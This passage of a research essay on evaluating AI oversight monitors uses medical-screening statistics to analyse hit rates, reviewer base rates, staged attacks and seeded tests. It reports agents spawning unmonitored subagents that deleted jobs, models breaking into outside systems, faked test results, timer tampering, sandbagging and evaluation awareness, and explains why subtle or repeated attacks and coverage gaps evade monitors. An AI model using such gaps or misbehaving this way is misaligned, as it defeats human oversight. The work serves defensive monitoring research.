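Sending reviewers fewer alerts raises their base rate, but the monitor then misses more attacks. If the developer tightened the monitor's threshold to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.3%, alerts would fall to about 3,060 and the reviewers' base rate would rise to 2%. The monitor would catch only 60% of attacks, so reviewers would have to confirm 88% of those it caught for the pipeline to catch as many as before. They would have more time for each alert, which might help, but Evans's radiologists caught 88% of cancers only when half the cases were cancers.

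An automated filter between the monitor and the reviewers can do better, provided it makes different errors from the monitor. The second check described earlier would leave reviewers with a queue that is 40% attacks, so they might well perform as people do on enriched test sets. If they confirmed 88% of the attacks they saw, the pipeline would catch 59% of all attacks, compared with 53% without the filter, even though the filter discards some attacks.

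That benefit depends on how rare attacks are. If one transcript in a million were an attack instead of one in 10,000, the same monitor and filter would leave reviewers with a queue in which about 0.7% of transcripts were again attacks. Jeremy Wolfe makes a similar point about breast screening in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If about 0.4% of women screened have cancer and software removes half of the cases from the radiologists' queue, the base rate for the rest rises only to 0.8%. It isn't known whether radiologists would treat those remaining cases as if the base rate were higher than 0.8%.

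Reviewers usually learn that an alert was false soon after they investigate it. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback tends to strengthen the criterion shift. Reviewers seldom learn about an attack they dismissed.

### When the aid misses the target

The best evidence on how people respond to software that flags suspicious cases comes from mammography. Kunar and colleagues pasted images of tumours onto real mammograms and asked volunteers without medical training to find them. In some experiments, a red box imitated a computer aid. Among the images with a tumour, 60% had a box around the tumour, 20% had a box in the wrong place and 20% had no box. A quarter of the images without a tumour also had a box.

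The first pair of experiments used a single type of cancer, which appeared in 50% or 2% of images. In the second pair, volunteers searched for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign, and 50% or 4% of images contained one. Each experiment had 24 volunteers. The table gives the share of cancers they missed.

| What the aid did | One type of cancer, 50% | One type of cancer, 2% | Eight masses, 50% | Eight masses, 4% |
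|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Marked another place | 2.5% | 14.8% | 24.8% | 24.4% |
| Left the image unmarked | 1.7% | 25.8% | 13.5% | 16.3% |
| No aid in use | 0.7% | 10.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |

With one type of cancer at 2% prevalence, volunteers missed 26% of the cancers that the aid left unmarked, compared with 10% without the aid. Weighting the three outcomes by how often they occurred gives an overall miss rate of 11.5% with the aid. So the aid shifted misses from the cancers it marked to those it didn't, without reducing them overall.

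Kunar and colleagues attribute this to overreliance, but some of it may have been reasonable. Cancer was present in 6.4% of the images the aid marked but only 0.5% of those it didn't, so an ideal observer trying to minimise total errors would also require more evidence in an unmarked image. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a similar experiment with students. The researchers likewise suggest that people adopt a stricter criterion for anything the software has not marked. In their experiment too, a missing mark did more harm when targets were rare.

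For eight masses, by contrast, the base rate had no detectable effect on misses, mainly because volunteers missed more than expected even when half the images contained a mass. At the lower base rate, the aid roughly halved the overall share of cancers missed, from 20% to 10%, but false alarms rose from 13% to about 36%. Pooling both kinds of mass gives a d′ of about 2.2 without the aid and 1.7 with it, while the criterion falls from about 0 to −0.5. These figures compare two small groups, so the drop in d′ may be chance, but the fall in misses seems to come from a greater readiness to report a mass.

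Experienced professionals also rely too much on software, which researchers call automation bias. *Automation bias in action* describes a study in which 10 readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few cancers. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked less at these cases. Two thirds of the 60 cases were cancers, so people can rely too much on an aid even when targets are common.

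Reviewers of an alert queue never see the transcripts that the monitor leaves unflagged, but other people do. An engineer who works with an agent every day and knows that a monitor is running is in a similar position to a radiologist looking at an unmarked mammogram. In the running example, only about one unflagged transcript in 40,000 is an attack, so the engineer has good reason to relax. But the engineer may be the only person able to notice the attacks that the monitor missed.

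A mark in the wrong place has a closer equivalent in the alert queue, which is a sabotaged transcript that the monitor flags because of a harmless step. The reviewer may check that step, find an innocent explanation and close the alert without reading the rest. In Kunar and colleagues' second task, marks in the wrong place also made people worse at identifying the cancers they did find. People correctly called 60% of those cancers cancerous, compared with 74% when there was no mark.

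Telling people how accurate the aid is doesn't necessarily help. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested 645 people on 200 mammograms each, 6% of which contained a cancer. The aid correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and half of the people who used it were told this figure. Those who were told raised more false alarms and had a lower d′, with no change in misses. The extra false alarms appeared only with the two less accurate aids.

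A likely reason is that the volunteers learned the aid's hit rate but not its precision. Only 7% to 17% of the marks were on a cancer, because the aid also marked 47 healthy images. Someone who hears that an aid finds 67% of cancers may conclude that a mark is 67% likely to be on a cancer. The experiment did not test this explanation, but a developer can avoid the problem by telling reviewers what share of alerts are real.

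Changing when people see the marks seems more promising. In Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched each image before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks immediately, with no increase in false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, few did. Reviewers of AI transcripts could read a transcript before they see the monitor's explanation. But they would still know that something had triggered an alert, and reading whole transcripts takes longer than checking a highlighted step.

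### How AI companies route alerts to reviewers

Anthropic runs monitors over records of its employees' AI use after the agents have acted. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises the company's risk report of that name, a second automated stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 transcripts a week to researchers for manual review. At that pace, researchers would need almost four years to read the running example's 10,074 alerts, so some filter is unavoidable.

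If 0.7% of the 50 transcripts reviewed each week contained a real attack, reviewers would see one about every three weeks. If 40% did, they would see 20 a week, and the prevalence effect would matter much less.

The monitors also read only some of the traffic. One monitor, which sees a model's output but not its instructions, covers all extended reasoning from common agent software. Another, which sees both, reads 25% of the consequential actions that agents take through common coding software. It reads 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools and about 0.02% of the rest. The share of attacks that a pipeline catches is therefore a product of four terms:

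share of traffic read × monitor's hit rate × share of real alerts the filter keeps × share that reviewers confirm

With the running example's monitor, a filter that discards no attacks and reviewers who confirm 70% of the attacks they see, the pipeline catches about 13% of attacks if the monitor reads a quarter of the traffic, and about 0.1% if it reads 0.2%. An agent that misbehaves repeatedly is easier to catch. If each attempt has an independent chance of detection, the pipeline has about an even chance of catching at least one of five attempts at the higher coverage. At the lower coverage, it would take about 660 attempts to reach the same chance.

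One incident in the risk report happened outside that coverage. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started other, unmonitored agents. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and people found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic says in a later update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it has expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

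Anthropic (2026) also used a two-stage search to look for past cybersecurity incidents. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents the company already knew about. An earlier search had missed one of them because it left out a set of transcripts, which employees found in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

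Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of a high hit rate. Even if the four were a random sample of all incidents, the 95% interval for the hit rate would run from about 40% to 100%. They were also not a random sample, because Anthropic had already found them by other means.

OpenAI has offered similar evidence for its own monitoring. It reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose 60% of attacks are blatant, and the monitor and the employees both catch all of those and nothing else. The monitor would flag every transcript that the employees flagged and still miss 40% of attacks.

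Both companies also test their monitors on staged attacks. Anthropic publishes how often its monitor flags them, but GovAI points out that the company does not publish how many get through the later filters to a human reviewer. GovAI also asks companies to report how often reviewers escalate the staged attacks they receive. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the 70% assumed here for human reviewers is too high or too low.

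## What can staged attacks show about real ones?

Companies measure a monitor's hit rate on attacks they have staged. Some attacks are easier to catch than others, so the hit rate depends on both the monitor and the case mix, meaning the proportions of easy and hard attacks in the test.

Suppose blatant attacks score 4 standard deviations above honest work on average, and subtle ones score 1.5 above. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor catches 95% of the blatant attacks and 20% of the subtle ones. If 73% of the attacks are blatant, its overall hit rate is 75%, as in the running example. If 73% are subtle, its hit rate is 41%. A developer who staged mostly blatant attacks would therefore badly overestimate how many subtle ones the monitor would catch, even with a large test and perfect labels.

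### Severe cases and healthy controls

In 1978 the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after promising early results. One reason was that the early studies covered too narrow a range of patients. A test looks better if researchers compare people with advanced disease to healthy volunteers, because that leaves out people with early disease and people with similar illnesses. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that doctors had hoped would reveal colon cancer.

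The mix of patients often changes along with the base rate. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* illustrates this with a disease defined as having a continuous trait above some threshold. In a population where the trait's average is lower, fewer people have the disease, and those who do are mostly just above the threshold. The test then misses a larger share of them, but it also raises fewer false alarms because most healthy people are further below the threshold. In this model, the hit rate and the rate of correct rejections each vary by about 30% between populations.

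Adding honest transcripts to a test set leaves the hit rate unchanged, as the earlier calculations assumed. But if further training makes a model take fewer shortcuts, the remaining shortcuts may also be milder, and the monitor would then catch a smaller share of them.

Medical data only partly fit this model. In 2013 Mariska Leeflang and colleagues analysed 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies of diagnostic tests. Between the lowest and highest base rates within a meta-analysis, the hit rate or the rate of correct rejections changed by up to 40 percentage points. False alarms tended to be more frequent where the disease was more common, as the model predicts, but hit rates showed no consistent trend. The base rate had a statistically significant effect in only eight of the meta-analyses. A developer should expect a monitor's error rates to change in a new setting, but can't assume the hit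 rate will rise or fall.

The blog post *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* compares 12 combinations of prompt and model on sabotage staged in four simulated settings. The best combination had an AUC of 99.3% there and 93.9% on reward hacks in software tasks. If the score distributions were bell curves of equal width, these AUCs would correspond to hit rates of about 87% and 44% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Some of the drop may come from picking the best of 12 on the same data that produced the 99.3%, but most of it probably comes from the different kind of misbehaviour.

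Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that one monitor's miss rate on the same tasks ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending only on how they produced the attacks. Evaluators therefore need a separate argument about which staged attacks, if any, resemble real ones to predict the miss rate in use. GovAI sets the same condition for the figures it wants companies to publish.

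### Natural and prompted misbehaviour

Using misbehaviour that nobody asked for can make a test more realistic. In October 2025 METR released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts in which 21 models worked on 403 software and research tasks. It contains both natural and prompted misbehaviour.

| Kind of transcript | Number | Did a person review the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural misbehaviour | 171 | Yes |
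| Prompted misbehaviour | 1,505 | Yes |
| Benign | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No |

The natural cases include 103 reward hacks. METR tried to add more by prompting models to cheat, but this did not work well. METR found no severe natural examples of sandbagging, so nearly all the sandbagging cases come from prompting, and all of the prompted cases come from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

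Prompted transcripts can contain traces of the staging. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that the user had told it to sabotage the task. These remarks would have made detection too easy, so METR had another model rewrite them so that the sabotage seemed to be Claude's own idea. It put the reasoning from all the other runs through the same process, so that a monitor could not recognise the staged runs by the editing. In a spot check of about a hundred runs, METR found no incorrect edits.

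The best monitors had an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacks and 78% of sandbagging.

These hit rates are higher than the 80% and 60% or so that the AUCs would predict if the curves had equal width. Slopes of roughly 0.5 and 0.4 would reconcile the hit rates with the AUCs, meaning that misbehaviour scores are at least twice as spread out as honest ones. A mixture of blatant and nearly invisible cases would produce such a spread. The slopes are only rough, because most monitors rarely gave a score between the two ends of the scale, and bell curves probably fit such scores badly.

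The natural and prompted groups contain different behaviour, so it doesn't follow that natural misbehaviour is easier to catch. Some sandbagging leaves no trace outside the model's reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning, the monitors became worse at detecting sandbagging but detected reward hacks about as well as before, though few of the reward hacks had visible reasoning to hide.

METR found the natural reward hacks by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using models to classify transcripts. A hack with an ordinary score and none of those words was therefore less likely to enter the dataset. The 87% hit rate applies only to hacks that METR had already found. If the test used all 103 hacks, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 79% to 93%.

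The main results leave out other doubtful behaviour too. When METR tested monitors for reward hacking, it compared the hacks with entirely benign runs and excluded runs with other labels, such as giving up early. That suits METR's purpose of separating runs with some kind of misbehaviour from runs with none, but it resembles a medical study that compares severe cases with healthy controls. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* did something similar in its software tasks, dropping runs with doubtful labels instead of correcting them.

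Some of the missed cases were not hard. In one run, an agent asked to make a program faster instead altered the clock that timed it. The monitor gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR thinks better prompts and stronger models would prevent many such failures. But it warns that the prompted examples are often obvious, and that a high score on MALT is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

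### Misbehaviour labelled as honest

METR's monitor results use only the reviewed transcripts. From these, METR estimates that about 6% of the 8,229 presumed-benign runs (about 490) are mislabeled. Developers who want to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% or less need thousands of honest transcripts, so they have a strong reason to use unreviewed ones.

Suppose the mislabelled runs contain real misbehaviour, and the running example's monitor flags 75% of it. The measured false-alarm rate is then

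0.06 × 75% + 0.94 × 1% ≈ 5.4%

although the true rate is 1%. More than four fifths of the apparent false alarms are really hits. The monitor's AUC would also appear to drop, from 0.98 to about 0.95. A developer who trusted the labels might raise the threshold until the measured false-alarm rate was 1%. At that threshold, the monitor would catch only about 17% of attacks.

This assumes that all the label errors conceal misbehaviour as serious as the attacks in the running example, and many may be minor or ambiguous. But models do misbehave without being told to. In *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, some agents with ordinary instructions invented successful test results after the real tests had failed. Others ran only the tests that passed and reported success.

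Rechecking labels only where the monitor disagrees with them makes the labels more accurate, but it also makes the monitor look better than it is, because nobody rechecks the wrong labels that the monitor agrees with.

Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and the monitor disagrees with 60% of those. Reviewers correct the labels it disagrees with, so the monitor is scored as right on those transcripts. On the other 40%, it makes the same mistake as the label, so it is scored as right there too. It therefore scores 100% on the mislabeled transcripts, where its true accuracy is 60%, and its overall accuracy is overstated by 4% × 40% = 1.6 percentage points. The blog post uses the same numbers but puts the limit on this overstatement at 0.8 points, from 4% × (60% − 40%). That is how far the monitor's accuracy would be understated if nobody corrected any labels.

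The researchers used different prompts for relabelling than for monitoring, so the real bias in their data should be smaller, though the models may still share blind spots. They accept the remaining bias because they care more about building a good monitor than about measuring it fairly.

The same practice can distort a hit rate much more when there are few known cases. Suppose the running example's monitor catches 128 of MALT's 171 natural cases, or 75%. Reviewers then check its alarms on the presumed-benign runs and find 370 more cases of misbehaviour. Because they checked only runs the monitor had flagged, it caught all 370. Its measured hit rate rises to 498 out of 541, or 92%, though it still misses a quarter of all misbehaviour.

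Ransohoff and Feinstein similarly warned that a medical test will look too accurate if doctors don't establish the diagnosis independently of the test result.

### Attacks that nobody looks for

If people review only the transcripts that a monitor flags, they find only the attacks it caught, so the measured hit rate is 100% whatever the true rate is. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

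A weaker form of this problem affects cancer screening trials, where doctors usually perform a biopsy only if a test result looks suspicious. Some people whose cancer the test missed are then counted as healthy. In a worked example from *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, this made the hit rate of a single test look 14% higher than it was. In the running example, an error of that size would turn a hit rate of 75% into about 86%. The size of the error did not depend on the base rate, so adding more people with cancer to the trial would not have reduced it.

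Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts removes the bias in principle, but it reveals very little when attacks are rare. In the running example, the monitor misses 25 attacks and leaves nearly 990,000 transcripts unflagged. A random 1,000 of these would contain 0.025 missed attacks on average, so reviewers would have a 97.5% chance of finding none.

Finding no attacks would also prove very little. By the rule of three, it would be consistent with up to 0.3% of unflagged transcripts being missed attacks, or almost 3,000. The monitor's true hit rate could then be as low as 2.5%. Reviewers would have to read about 112,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding even one of the 25 missed attacks. That would take about 43 years at 50 transcripts a week, the number Anthropic's researchers review from their own monitors.

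Reports from employees don't start from the monitor's alarms, but they can have a different bias. GovAI objects to OpenAI's use of them because staff may notice only obvious misbehaviour, in which case subtle attacks would be underrepresented. More reports would make the estimated hit rate more precise, but they wouldn't correct this bias unless employees got better at noticing subtle attacks.

Anthropic also tested its monitors on real incidents, using the records of three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Its new monitors, which read an agent's reasoning after it has acted, caught two of the incidents and missed the most worrying one. In that case, the model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, which led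 the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

Two catches out of three give a 95% interval of about 9% to 99%, so the incidents are almost no evidence about the overall hit rate. They were more useful in revealing a kind of case that Anthropic had not thought to stage, a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

Outsiders' assessments also depend on which examples a company publishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, they judged that the company's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

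### When the attacker chooses the base rate

A deliberate attacker may respond to the monitor, so the base rate of attacks depends partly on the monitor's hit rate. This differs from medical screening, where a better scanner does not make tumours rarer.

Suppose an attacker gains G from an attack that the monitor misses and loses L from one that it catches. With a hit rate of H, the attacker's expected gain is

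(1 − H)G − HL

This is negative once H exceeds G ÷ (G + L). If the possible gain and loss are equal, a hit rate above 50% is enough to deter the attacker. The hit rate has to exceed 90% if the gain is nine times the loss, but only 10% if the loss is nine times the gain.

The hit rate in this rule is the chance that somebody acts on the attack, which may be much lower than the monitor's own hit rate. On its own, the monitor in the running example, with a hit rate of 75%, would deter an attacker whose gain was less than three times the loss. If reviewers confirm 70% of real alerts, the pipeline catches about 53% of attacks and deters only attackers whose gain is less than about 1.1 times the loss. If the monitor also reads only a quarter of the traffic, that limit falls to about 0.15 times the loss.

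An average over a test set can also mislead about deterrence, which depends on the hit rate for the attacks that an attacker would choose. In the mixture of blatant and subtle attacks, the monitor catches 75% overall, but an attacker who can carry out a subtle attack faces a hit rate of only 20%. If the gain from success equals the loss from being caught, a 75% hit rate would deter this attacker, but a 20% hit rate would not.

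Deterring attacks makes a monitor look worse by some measures, such as precision. As attacks become rarer, almost all the alerts reviewers see are false alarms. If reviewers then become more reluctant to confirm an alert, as people often do when targets are rare, the pipeline's hit rate falls and attacking may become worthwhile again.

It is uncertain how well this reasoning applies to AI agents, because it requires an agent that has some idea of the hit rate and counts getting caught as a loss. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents never tried to conceal what they had done, and Anthropic attributes their behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning in pursuit of the task. A better monitor would have caught more of that behaviour but might not have discouraged any of it. If an agent does take the risk of detection into account, a test may give a misleadingly low base rate because the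 agent may suspect it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### Repeated attempts

Even a monitor with a modest hit rate will probably catch an attacker who keeps trying, provided its misses are independent. The chance of at least one hit in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − H)ⁿ, where H is the hit rate. With a hit rate of 75%, that chance is 99.9% after five attempts.

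But the monitor may miss several attempts for the same reason. The table compares independent misses with two alternatives. In one, each agent makes only blatant or only subtle attacks, in the proportions used above. In the other, the monitor gives every attempt by the same agent the same verdict. The hit rate on a single attempt is 75% in all three columns.

| Attempts by one agent | Independent misses | Each agent keeps to blatant or subtle attacks | Same verdict every time |
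|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% | 75% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 91% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97% | 75% |

If a monitor misses one attempt in four and its misses are independent, about one agent in 1,000 remains undetected after five attempts. That rises to one in four if the monitor gives the same verdict on every attempt by a given agent. The single-attempt hit rate is the same in both cases, so developers would have to test several attempts by the same agent to see whether the misses cluster.

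Copies of one model are especially likely to repeat each other's behaviour. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model attacked the same target in four separate runs of the same evaluation. If a monitor accepted the reasoning in one run, it would probably accept similar reasoning in the others.

Repeated attempts also give the attacker more chances to succeed. If misses are independent and the monitor's hit rate is 75%, an agent that makes five attempts has about a 76% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. Whether repetition favours the monitor or the attacker depends on what happens after the first alarm. If people stop the agent and its copies, an agent that needs only one undetected attack has a 25% chance of success, because its first attempt either succeeds or ends the series. If nobody acts on the alarm, L is zero and no hit rate below 100% deters the agent, which needs four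 attempts on average to get one past the monitor.

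## How should monitor evaluations be designed and reported?

A developer deciding whether to rely on a monitor needs to know how many attacks it catches, how many honest transcripts it flags and what people do with the alerts. One test set can't supply all of this. Real attacks are scarce, so evaluators have to stage them to measure hits, while measuring a low false-alarm rate takes thousands of honest transcripts. Reviewers' performance also depends on how often they see a real attack. A sound design therefore measures each of these separately, then combines the results for whatever base rate of attacks the developer expects. Tests with human reviewers cost more than software-only tests, which are fairly cheap.

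### Separate samples for attacks and honest work

The developer stages several types of attack, calculates a hit rate for each, and measures the false-alarm rate on a separate sample of ordinary traffic. The developer reports these rates instead of combining them into an accuracy figure, so the proportion of attacks in the test doesn't affect the result. Readers who expect a different mix of blatant and subtle attacks can also use the hit rates for each attack type to calculate the overall hit rate for that mix.

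The main drawback is that each attack type needs its own sample. With 100 attacks of one type and a hit rate of 20%, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%, so estimating the hit rate this precisely for five types takes 500 staged attacks.

The honest transcripts should be a random sample of the work the monitor will read, including work that looks odd. In a forum comment, monika j, who is developing a monitoring benchmark, argues against removing mildly suspicious behaviour from the honest set. Removing it would make the threshold too low, and the deployed monitor would flag too much ordinary work.

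For the false-alarm rate, reviewers need to read only the transcripts that the monitor flags, which avoids the expense of checking thousands by hand. Suppose 6% of the sample contains misbehaviour that nobody knows about, which is METR's estimate for the unreviewed runs in its MALT dataset. If reviewers recognise the misbehaviour among the running example's alerts and remove it, the measured false-alarm rate is 0.98%, close to the true rate of 1%. Reading only the flagged transcripts doesn't work for the hit rate, because reviewers wouldn't see the attacks that the monitor missed.

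The main objection is that a list of attack types contains only what the developer has thought of. Anthropic's monitors missed an incident that mixed signs of simulation and reality, a combination the company had not thought to stage. A developer can add an attack type after each such incident, but collecting more samples of the types already listed can't make up for a missing one.

### A threshold fixed before the test

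Collot and colleagues recommend choosing a judge's threshold on labelled data separate from the data used to assess the judge. A monitor's developer would choose its model, prompt and threshold using one set of transcripts, record all three, and then run the frozen monitor once on a second set.

Scoring the chosen prompt on the second set removes the inflation that comes from picking the best scorer. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 100 attacks, and each prompt has a true hit rate of 75%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the ten would typically score about 82%. In practice, the prompts would tend to miss the same attacks, so the inflation would be smaller.

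The developer should also decide in advance how to count refusals. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored refusals as maximum suspicion, which pushed up one monitor's false-alarm rate. A developer who treated refusals as missing results could report a lower rate for the same monitor.

Freezing the monitor roughly doubles the data needed, and the results stop being valid whenever someone changes a component. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic occasionally updates the filters in its monitoring pipeline without evaluating the effect on the hit rate. Rerunning a stored test after every change takes little effort when the monitor is software. But if the team keeps adjusting the monitor in response to the same test set, that set gradually becomes a training set, so the developer should replace part of it from time to time.

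### The base rate as an experimental factor

The developer can test whether rarity changes reviewers' judgement by placing the same cases in queues where 50%, 10% or 1% of the transcripts are attacks. Telling only half of the reviewers the percentage separates the effect of being told the rate from the effect of experiencing it.

The queue should consist of transcripts the monitor has flagged, since reviewers rarely see others. Past false alarms can supply the honest cases. In the running example, with one attack in 10,000 transcripts, about 0.7% of flagged transcripts are attacks, so the 1% condition is close to what reviewers would face at work.

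A reviewer who has already judged a transcript can't judge it afresh, so each transcript should appear in all three conditions but go to different reviewers in each. Each reviewer should work in only one condition, because expectations from a queue with frequent attacks can carry over to the next queue. Reviewers differ a lot, so each condition needs many of them.

This part of the design takes the most time. The radiologists in Evans's study caught 88% of cancers in the laboratory and 70% in the clinic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large, the experiment needs about 80 judgements of attacks in each condition. At a base rate of 1%, that requires 8,000 transcripts. If each transcript takes ten minutes to review, running all three conditions with and without a stated rate takes about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. The true figure is probably higher,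 because this estimate assumes independent judgements and one reviewer's judgements usually aren't independent. Dropping the 1% condition would cut the time to about 320 hours, and the developer could then measure performance at low base rates in the live queue.

It is much easier to test whether the frequency of attacks affects a monitor's scores than a person's, because a model without memory can judge the same transcript repeatedly. If the monitor reads each transcript in a fresh call and its prompt states no base rate, a quick check is enough. If it sees several transcripts together, the developer can build batches of 100 with 1, 10 or 50 attacks, keep a few attacks and honest transcripts in fixed positions, and compare the scores of those transcripts between batches. The direction of any change is hard to predict, because earlier verdicts and the content of earlier cases can shift a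 model's judgements in opposite directions.

In theory, telling a monitor that 1% of transcripts are attacks, instead of 50%, should lower its log-odds for every transcript by ln(99), or about 4.6. Telling it 10% should lower them by ln(9), or about 2.2. The developer can report the actual shift as a multiple of the theoretical one, along with how much the shift varies between transcripts. The variation matters because a new threshold can correct only a uniform shift.

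For human reviewers, the remedy depends on how their hit and false-alarm rates change. If both rates fall along the same ROC curve, reviewers have become more reluctant to escalate, and the company could change its instructions or rewards. If the hit rate falls while the false-alarm rate stays the same, reviewers are discriminating less well and may need more time or better information.

An experiment of this kind lasts days or weeks, and its participants know they are in a study, so it can't show what happens to someone who has closed false alerts for a year.

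### Known attacks in live traffic

The most realistic test inserts known attacks into live traffic without telling reviewers which cases they are. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes planting flaws throughout AI agents' activity, such as a hidden backdoor in a code change, and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airports do something similar with threat image projection. Clinical laboratories must also process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions.

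Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind on the people who review AI monitors' alerts. Anthropic says it has not extensively tested how well its automated summaries and reviewers work, and OpenAI has not yet set reliability standards for its reviewers.

The gap matters because so few alerts reach a person. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. If those 50 were selected at random, a flagged attack would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a reviewer. The filters that select them presumably do far better, but the monitor's hit rate doesn't measure how much better.

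Evaluators should insert harmless versions of attacks as agent activity rather than put them straight into the monitor's queue, because a test that starts at the queue can't reveal traffic that the monitor never reads. Charnock and colleagues describe two such gaps. METR's assessors found that Anthropic's monitoring entirely missed calls to subagents (agents started by other agents). OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic was unmonitored, yet its reasoning monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

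The developer then records whether the monitor read each attack and flagged it, whether the filters kept it, whether a reviewer escalated it, and when each step happened. Pistillo and colleagues divide the total delay into the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to mitigation. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A test that measured only the time to the flag would have missed most of that delay.

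#### Effects on the reviewers

Inserting attacks raises the base rate that reviewers experience, which changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Suppose reviewers read 50 alerts a week, of which about 0.7% are real attacks. The table shows the hit rate of an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 3 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad.

| Inserted attacks that reach reviewers | Share of the queue that is attacks | Ideal reviewer's hit rate |
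|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 45% |
| 1 a week | 2.7% | 62% |
| 5 a week | 9.8% | 78% |

Real reviewers would probably shift less than this, but in the same direction. A hit rate measured with five inserted attacks a week therefore applies only while the company keeps inserting them at that rate. At one a week, the distortion is smaller, but collecting 80 cases takes a year and a half. The company could also vary the insertion rate monthly and check whether the hit rate changes with it.

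A permanent programme avoids the problem, because testing then takes place under working conditions. It might also improve detection, as probe trials did in laboratory searches. Becker and colleagues suggest that inserted targets could be used to detect when someone's performance dips and they need a break. They also recommend immediate feedback, especially after a miss. In their last experiment, people improved slightly at finding the type of target inserted less often, but only if they got feedback. The evidence for this benefit of feedback is weak, because the improvement from inserting targets did not differ significantly between the groups with and without it.

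A serious drawback of the programme is that reviewers may respond to a real attack as if it were a drill, because with five inserted attacks a week, about 93% of the attacks they see are artificial. Everyone involved should treat an escalated case as real until somebody has checked it against the list of inserted attacks.

#### Cases that look artificial

Griffin and colleagues found that staged attacks can contain wording that gives them away, which can make a monitor's hit rate too high or too low. Human reviewers may notice other clues, such as a project with no history or a code change that is missing from the company's repository. Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded tests to overstate real detection, since people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

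If every artificial transcript is an attack, a reviewer can identify the attacks by noticing which transcripts are artificial. The developer should also insert artificial honest cases, such as past false alarms with the names and details changed. Evans and colleagues similarly inserted equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer.

A separate group can check how convincing the inserted alerts are by trying to tell them apart from an equal number of real ones. If the group classifies 50 out of 100 alerts correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy is roughly 40% to 60%, so any clues that distinguish the two kinds are at most modest.

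#### Incident counts

Inserted cases can also distort a company's statistics. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, and that many came from the company's own testing. Without the number of test cases, outsiders can't tell how many alerts concerned real behaviour.

Someone outside the review team should keep a register of every inserted transcript. When a reviewer escalates a case, a designated person checks the register before anyone acts on the alert. The company then removes inserted cases from its alert and incident counts.

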